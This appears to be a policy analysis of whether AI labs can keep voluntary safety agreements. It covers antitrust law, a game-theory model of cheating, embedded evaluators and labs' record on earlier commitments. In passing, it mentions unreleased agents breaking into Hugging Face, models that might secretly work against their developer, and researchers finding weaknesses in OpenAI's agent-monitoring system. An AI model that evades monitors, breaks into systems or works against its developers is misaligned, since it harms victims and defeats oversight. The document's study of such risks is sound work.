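The Defense Production Act already offers a way for the government to sponsor an agreement between competitors. Its section 708, published as the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, sets out these main steps:

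1. Finding: the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to programmes that prepare for it.
2. Consultation: the president can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official. The official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC, and get the Attorney General's approval, before consulting companies. The official also issues rules for how companies may draft and carry out an agreement.
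3. Sponsorship: the official or a delegate chairs the meetings where companies draft the agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and the chair sends them a full transcript.
4. Approval: the official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find, in writing, that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
5. Supervision: a federal employee attends the companies' meetings, and the government can change or end the agreement at any time. It expires after five years unless officials renew it.

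In return, the companies get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. Unlike agency guidance, the defence also applies to private lawsuits. But it covers only what companies do to develop or carry out the agreement, and only if they follow its terms. If the government approved joint cyberattack tests and the labs used the same meetings to agree on release dates, the defence would not cover the agreement on release dates.

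The Energy Department has used section 708 for nuclear fuel. Following an executive order from President Trump, it brought American nuclear companies together to produce more fuel at home and end the country's reliance on foreign enriched uranium. Their agreement lets them plan jointly for the whole supply chain, from mining to recycling. Without section 708's protection, competitors who planned production together would run a serious legal risk.

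In April 2026 the Justice Department consulted the FTC and approved an updated version of the agreement and its plans of action. The department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary* describes the companies' antitrust defence as "limited" and says officials will keep monitoring them.

An AI agreement could follow the same steps, and Felstead suggests section 708 as a subject for further study. Section 708 would probably suit shared security tests better than a pause. A pause would reduce output, whereas the nuclear companies are cooperating to increase it, and the Attorney General would have to find that no less restrictive agreement would work. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, which could be a problem if Meta and others stayed out. The president would have to start the process, and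 in September he called fear of AI a hoax.

The process is also slow. In June 2026, Trump invoked section 708 so that weapons makers could cooperate on shortages of munitions. The Pentagon official responsible said he had been working on such an agreement since around the previous September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Labs would need an approved agreement in place before a dangerous model appeared, because starting the process then would be too late.

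Much of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it is unclear whether Congress did so after September 2026. A law signed on 2 September extended various expiring programmes and powers, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing money under the Act in October, but Congress may have approved those funds earlier. Congress has traditionally exempted section 708 from the expiry date, so the section probably remains available either way.

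### European law

Labs that sell in Europe must also follow EU competition law, which can apply to coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information even when companies have no formal agreement. A senior European Commission official made this point about pricing software in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). By the same reasoning, labs that told each other their release dates could break the law even if none of them had promised to delay a release.

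EU law is more favourable to joint research. A 2023 EU regulation states that such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills or assets, as two labs with different testing methods might. But an American waiver, or an agreement approved under section 708, wouldn't bind the European Commission. Labs that wanted to pause together worldwide would have to satisfy the Commission separately.

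## Why would a lab keep an agreement that no one can enforce?

A lab has a selfish reason to keep such an agreement if it would lose more from the agreement's collapse than it could gain by cheating. AI labs may often lack this reason. They do most of their work in secret, so rivals might never notice a breach, and a lab that expects the race to end soon has little reason to care what happens afterwards.

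### When honesty pays

Suppose the two scaffolding firms have agreed to check every scaffold. Each month either firm can secretly skip the checks, and its score for the month depends on what both firms do:

- T = 5 if it skips the checks while the other firm does them
- R = 3 if both firms do the checks
- P = 1 if the agreement has broken down and neither firm does them

Let q be the chance that, in any month when one firm cheats, the other notices. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next month compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, ten points next month are worth nine points now. Once a firm notices cheating, both firms permanently stop checking.

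A firm that cheats once gains T − R, or 2 points, this month. If the other firm notices, the cheat gets P instead of R in every later month, so it loses 2 points a month from then on. Next month's loss counts δ times as much as a loss today, the following month's δ² times as much, and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) times the monthly loss. Honesty therefore pays if

q × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

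or, after multiplying both sides by 1 − δ,

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

With these scores, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). A firm will stay honest if its δ is at least 0.5 when the other firm always notices cheating, or at least 0.8 when the other firm notices only a quarter of the time. The same condition applies to a firm that plans to cheat every month.

For labs, a round might be one generation of models, and δ also depends on whether there will be another round worth cooperating in. Suppose a lab's δ would normally be 0.95, but the lab sees a 30% chance that someone will gain a decisive lead before the next generation and make the agreement worthless. Its δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The lab would then keep the agreement only if rivals noticed cheating at least about half the time, so noticing a quarter of the time would not be enough.

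### What makes cheating tempting

The same formula shows how other problems add to the temptation. Each row below changes one score and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Problem | Change | δ needed if rivals always notice | δ needed if they notice a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A prize for finishing first | T rises to 8 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Weak penalties | P rises to 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
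| Competition from non-signatories | R falls to 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

A prize for finishing first weakens the agreement by both raising T and lowering δ. Non-signatories matter only if they hurt honest labs more than labs that cheat. An outsider that took one point from every score would leave the condition unchanged, but a lab that spends two months on tests will probably lose more customers to the outsider than a lab that skips them.

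Secrecy and vague wording both lower q. If labs promise only to test their models "thoroughly", rivals may know exactly what a lab did and still be unable to call it a breach. They could check a promise of 200 hours of outside testing against the testers' time sheets.

The formula assumes that each lab expects the other to be honest, so it shows that an agreement can last but not that one will start. It also leaves out false alarms. If there is a 5% chance each round that a lab wrongly accuses another, and any accusation ends the agreement permanently, the agreement will last about 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. Suspending it for a round or two instead would do less damage after a mistake, but would also deter cheating less.

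The threat to end an agreement permanently if one firm cheats may not be believable. After a breakdown, both firms would do better to start again, so a firm that cheats can hope to be forgiven. With six labs the threat is even less believable, because five would have to give up a useful agreement to punish one.

### Reputation

Anthropic says it keeps burdensome promises because they bring other benefits. Amodei says many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

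If he is right, honesty helps a lab hire better staff, which raises R, and a record of broken promises would make hiring harder, which lowers P. But recruits who know that a lab has promised to test its models usually won't know whether it skipped a test last month, so reputation also depends on q.

Amodei also admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices, and that this is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would mislead rival labs about its importance.

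Fear of accidents also makes labs careful with their own models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, called models that go rogue a business risk. But this fear is a weaker reason to keep a promise that mostly protects other people, such as a promise to pause because a rival's model failed a test.

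### Promises with a way out

An escape clause lets a lab stop doing what it promised without breaking its word. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

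There is a fair argument for requiring a pause only from a lab with a significant lead, since a lab that stopped alone might only hand the lead to someone less careful. But if three labs within two months of each other all adopt this rule, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three find the same danger in their models.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

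OpenAI's clause looks a little like each scaffolding firm's threat to stop checking if the other does, which keeps both of them checking. But any developer can trigger the clause, including one that never promised anything. A careless company abroad could therefore release OpenAI from a safeguard even if every signatory kept its word. An agreement between labs could avoid this by listing whose conduct counts and having someone other than the lab decide whether the condition has been met.

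A lab can also rewrite its promise. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safety protections by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped this promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the change.

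Labs need to update their policies as they learn more, but a lab that can change the rules alone can always stay in compliance by weakening them. A joint agreement could require, say, 90 days' notice and the consent of most other signatories before a weaker rule takes effect.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The most ambitious attempt to detect cheating is to put outsiders inside the labs. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch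 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The two companies have since taken different approaches. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on removing some narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly question a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

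These terms seem to have taken hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

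OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. All four have shorter or narrower jobs than Altman's pledge implied, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research: six people spend four months looking for signs that models might secretly work against OpenAI's intentions.
- METR: its staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second, broader assessment depends on further talks.
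- Transluce: it spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire: it studies the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, which was the first task on Amodei's list. They can't access the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

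Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and so knew how such a collaboration works. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

Outside researchers have found problems that the labs missed. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. This work usefully tests a lab's safeguards and reasoning, but that isn't quite the same as finding out whether the lab broke a promise.

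Coverage is a problem even at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, adding that large banks have teams of resident examiners. If six people can properly examine a quarter of a lab's work, and the lab can't predict which quarter, q is about 0.25. The lab would still need a δ of 0.8 to stay honest in the scaffolders' game. Doubling the team might bring that down to about 0.67.

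For an agreement between labs to work, the other signatories must also find out when one lab breaches it. They would learn this slowly from published reports, and more quickly if each lab authorised its evaluators to tell the others which rule it had broken, without giving technical details.

### Who pays the evaluators

Labs choose their own evaluators, and at least one lab also pays its evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

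Anthropic's own later criteria seem to support this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that they require evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

Evaluators could instead raise their own money. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk upsetting a lab. Few others could raise as much. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access.

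A common fund would help most if somebody other than the labs also assigned the evaluators. If five evaluators compete for a lab's business, the strictest will worry about losing it. An evaluator would lose nothing by being strict if each signatory paid a fixed fee and a neutral body chose the evaluator by lot. The White House Accord sets up neither the fee nor the neutral body, since it names no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*.

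### Penalties without a regulator

Expelling a member is the simplest penalty, but it works only if membership is worth having. A lab expelled from an information-sharing group stops receiving warnings, but the other members also lose its warnings, and the expelled lab no longer has to follow the rules. A group of six labs might well prefer to overlook a breach than expel a member.

A contract could set a fine instead. In the scaffolders' game, cheating gains a firm 2 points, so if the other firm notices a quarter of the time, the fine alone would have to be 8 points to deter cheating. American courts might refuse to enforce such a fine, because they generally reject contractual penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. If a lab skipped a test for biological risk, most of the danger would fall on the public, and its rivals might struggle to prove any loss.

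Employees are often the first to know about a breach. But OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers may discourage others from reporting one, because its stated reason reportedly involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. METR has asked labs to allow private interviews with staff, which would at least give employees an approved way to speak. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who work on certain severe risks if they report dangers to the authorities. It doesn't seem to protect an employee who tells a rival lab that her employer has broken the labs' agreement.

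Insurers could offer lower premiums to labs that passed an audit, and would then have their own reasons to check on them. However, insurers normally set prices using past claims, and there are very few for escaped AI agents. A policy would also limit the payout, and that limit might be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

Large customers have more influence today. A bank could require outside testing in its contract with a lab and cancel if the lab skipped it. The lab would then owe the testing to a paying client, not just to its rivals. But customers care mostly about the products they buy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so no customer had a contract covering them.

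### How law can harden a promise

A government can enforce a promise even if it was made voluntarily. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive claims, roughly those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. LawAI counts the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI.

Suppose a lab's website says outside experts test every model before release, and the lab skips the tests for two of its five models. The FTC could argue that the claim deceived customers, even though no law required the tests. The FTC's case would be much weaker if the website had said the lab "aims to" arrange outside tests, or if the lab had made the promise only in a private agreement with its rivals. So publishing an agreement makes it easier to enforce, but also gives lawyers a reason to make the wording vague.

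The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But if a signatory falsely told customers that an external auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat that as deception. The largest penalties usually come later, if a company breaks an order that settled an earlier case. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking such an order on privacy.

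The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an inquiry that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News reports that the inquiry concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. As far as is publicly known, it does not concern broken agreements between the labs.

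About two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the request also covered some marketing materials. Investigators could use these materials and the safeguard records to compare what a lab told customers with what it did, but the FTC hasn't said this is its aim.

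The inquiry is separate from the FTC's 2024 study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, which was about competition. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the new inquiry without saying whether it had found any violations or what action might follow. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which is overseeing the Accord. States can act without him, and Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the subpoenas became public.

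California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If labs copied the terms of a joint agreement into their frameworks, the state could enforce those terms. A lab could still weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

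The $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion a year, so the embarrassment of a public finding would probably deter it more. Anthropic backed SB 53, but The Decoder reports that Amodei has since said transparency laws like it are no longer enough.

Europe's penalties are much larger. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it is tied to binding duties in the AI Act. A lab that signs the code and follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, while a lab that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but it can expose a breach of the Act, for which the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.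 Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the models it offers in Europe.

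## Have labs kept their earlier voluntary commitments?

Labs have mostly kept promises that took little effort or that also advertised their products. Their record on harder promises looks worse, and outsiders often can't check it. The best evidence comes from two sets of promises that many companies made to governments rather than to each other, at the White House from 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Rival companies accepted nearly identical terms, so researchers can compare what each one did.

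### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

- attack their own models to find dangers, and have outsiders do so too (red-teaming)
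- work towards sharing information about risks
- protect unreleased weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests
- study risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The commitments had no deadline. Companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

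The companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". The only definite step they committed to was setting up or joining a forum that "can facilitate" this sharing. A company could therefore meet this commitment by joining a forum without sharing anything there.

The July version, which OpenAI also published, applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company could therefore release its strongest model yet without testing it if a rival had already released a stronger one. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version specified which test results should stop a release or when a company may publish model weights. Ee and O'Brien pointed out both omissions at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

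The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, addressed releases. Nine of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already made the White House commitments. The others were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (Z.ai). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

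Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't do so, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

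### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

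The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Promise | Average score | Would a company that kept it have to show this publicly? |
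|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Usually, but half the companies had nothing to mark |
| Public reporting | 64% | Yes, because publishing is the promise |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Not necessarily |
| Information sharing | 53% | No |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Yes, at least its procedures |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Not necessarily |
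| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Yes, because nobody responds to a secret reward |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | No |

The study gives two averages for model weight security because it scores Palantir, a data analytics company, at zero in one place and 100% in another. Whichever Palantir score is used, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points.

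Results differ widely across the four indicators for information sharing. All 16 companies had joined a forum, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Nine had shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passes on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

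### How much does secrecy distort the scores?

Because the study counts only public evidence, a company that keeps a promise in private scores the same as one that breaks it. This matters most for the security of model weights. A lab that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, and every lab that sells access to a closed model has a strong commercial reason to guard the weights. The low score is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about their security, but weak evidence that it is poor.

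Secrecy about weight security can't explain the low overall average, though, because that category is worth only three of the 30 points. If all 16 companies secretly had perfect security, the average would rise from 53% to about 61%.

Some of the other low scores are also hard to excuse. The red-teaming promise commits companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, so a company that red-teamed its models and published nothing about it broke part of that promise. This disclosure requirement contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that public reporting was the only promise that required companies to publish anything.

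Other scores are too generous. Eight companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images even though they made no models that produce either, which raised each one's total by up to 13 percentage points. Companies also got credit for sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members didn't announce their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, after the study's cut-off.

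A low score doesn't always mean a company broke a commitment, either, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model and the July text exempted flagships weaker than GPT-4 from several promises. The overall average is therefore a rough guide at best. Results for single indicators are more useful, especially where companies promised to publish something.

### Who published a safety framework?

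The Seoul promise is easier to check because a framework either exists or doesn't. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven of the 20 signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The other 11 had published frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft, so at most 11 of the 20 met the deadline, or ten of the original 16.

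Nvidia had published a framework by December 2025, but the other six on METR's list had not. Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing it.

Counting documents also overstates the companies' compliance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies against every part of the pledge and found that most had fallen short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

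### What the frameworks are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 frameworks, found that a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many of the commitments were so vague that readers couldn't tell whether a company had kept them.

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks.

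| Company | Signed in Seoul | Has published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

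Four companies had no framework, although two of them had promised one in Seoul. Those two got a D− and an F, as did the two that hadn't promised one, so among these four companies, the signatories' safety policies were no better than the others'.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the previous index, from December 2025, with a C+ or a C, while five others got a D or D− (Fortune, 2025). The institute has since added indicators for military use and serious incidents, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company became less careful. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its experts chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so their factual findings are probably more reliable than the exact grades.

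The Seoul text requires that people be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The experts found that the companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative, which makes this hard to assess.

The Seoul commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for a lab whose rivals are less careful, but it lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a lab could argue that it is still keeping its promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

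### Disputed breaches

Meta says it kept its White House promise to share information by publishing documents about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected this, because they gave points for information sharing only if a company had shared something beyond what it told the public. The wording of the promise gives Meta some support, since it doesn't require the information to be confidential, and governments and rivals can read public documents. But the companies separately promised to publish reports, so the promise to share would add almost nothing if publishing also counted as sharing. Meta's reading is therefore possible but not very convincing. The disagreement made little difference to Meta's score, as it still got three of the four points, mostly for its contacts with other companies.

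The dispute with Salesforce is about facts. Salesforce says it kept the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, because it runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting security problems. Under the White House text, an existing bounty counts only if it includes AI systems. Wang and colleagues couldn't find any statement that Salesforce's does, so they gave the company no point. Salesforce may well be right, and it could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the programme's rules saying that AI systems are included.

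Access to unreleased models is a more serious matter. Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". The government had just announced those agreements, so it had little reason to draw attention to a breach of the earlier ones.

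A few more words in each promise, such as "non-public information", "including AI systems" or "at least 30 days before release", could have prevented these arguments. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of precision, and that each company regularly report in public how it has kept each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but don't take the page as proof that it kept them.

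### Did the promises change what labs do?

Self-interest explains part of the companies' record. Public reporting provides the clearest evidence, because companies can't blame secrecy for failing to do it. In a single paragraph of their commitments, the companies promised to publish both what their models can do and their safety evaluations. All 16 published what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations.

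Other results fit this explanation less well. A bug bounty is cheap and improves the product, yet eight companies scored zero on that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic let government evaluators examine their models, even though this takes staff time and can produce embarrassing findings. Cost and effort probably matter as well as profit. Every company joined a forum, which requires just a signature, but only two showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers on the White House's list, which requires specialists in biology, cybersecurity and several other fields.

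It is harder to tell whether the White House commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. This is plausible, because the White House had negotiated with those seven first.

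OpenAI got full marks for information sharing in the 2025 study, but in its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The White House text didn't include such a requirement, so a lab could get full marks without having one.

The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to write safety frameworks sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, so for them the pledge mostly described existing practice. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, an OpenAI executive described the commitments as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the frameworks, covered three at first and later twelve. Some companies would have written one without the summit, but a fixed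 deadline and a public list of those that missed it presumably hurried others along.

The institute's 2026 index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their published frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. The institute relies partly on the companies' own accounts and can't verify them independently.

Since 2025, improvements have also been harder to credit to the Seoul pledge. The institute notes that five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A lab that improves its framework today may be responding more to California's SB 53 than to its Seoul pledge.

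## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Self-policing seems to work best when outsiders do the inspecting, a bad result hurts the company, and a government agency can step in. American chemical companies began with almost none of these, while nuclear plant operators have all three. The law requires stockbrokers to join a private regulator. Companies that make DNA to order test each new member of their group once and then rely on trust.

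### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices that every member had to accept.

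The practices set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, but it decided how much and how fast, and graded its own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but never had.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, tested whether self-regulation works without penalties. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions of 246 chemicals that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry, and measured how the gap changed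 from year to year.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The finding about improvement is less certain, because it stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. But they found no sign that membership helped, with or without that adjustment. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace.

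*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Another statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

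Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Similarly, an AI model that damages its developer's network harms the lab itself, while one that helps a stranger build a weapon mostly harms other people.

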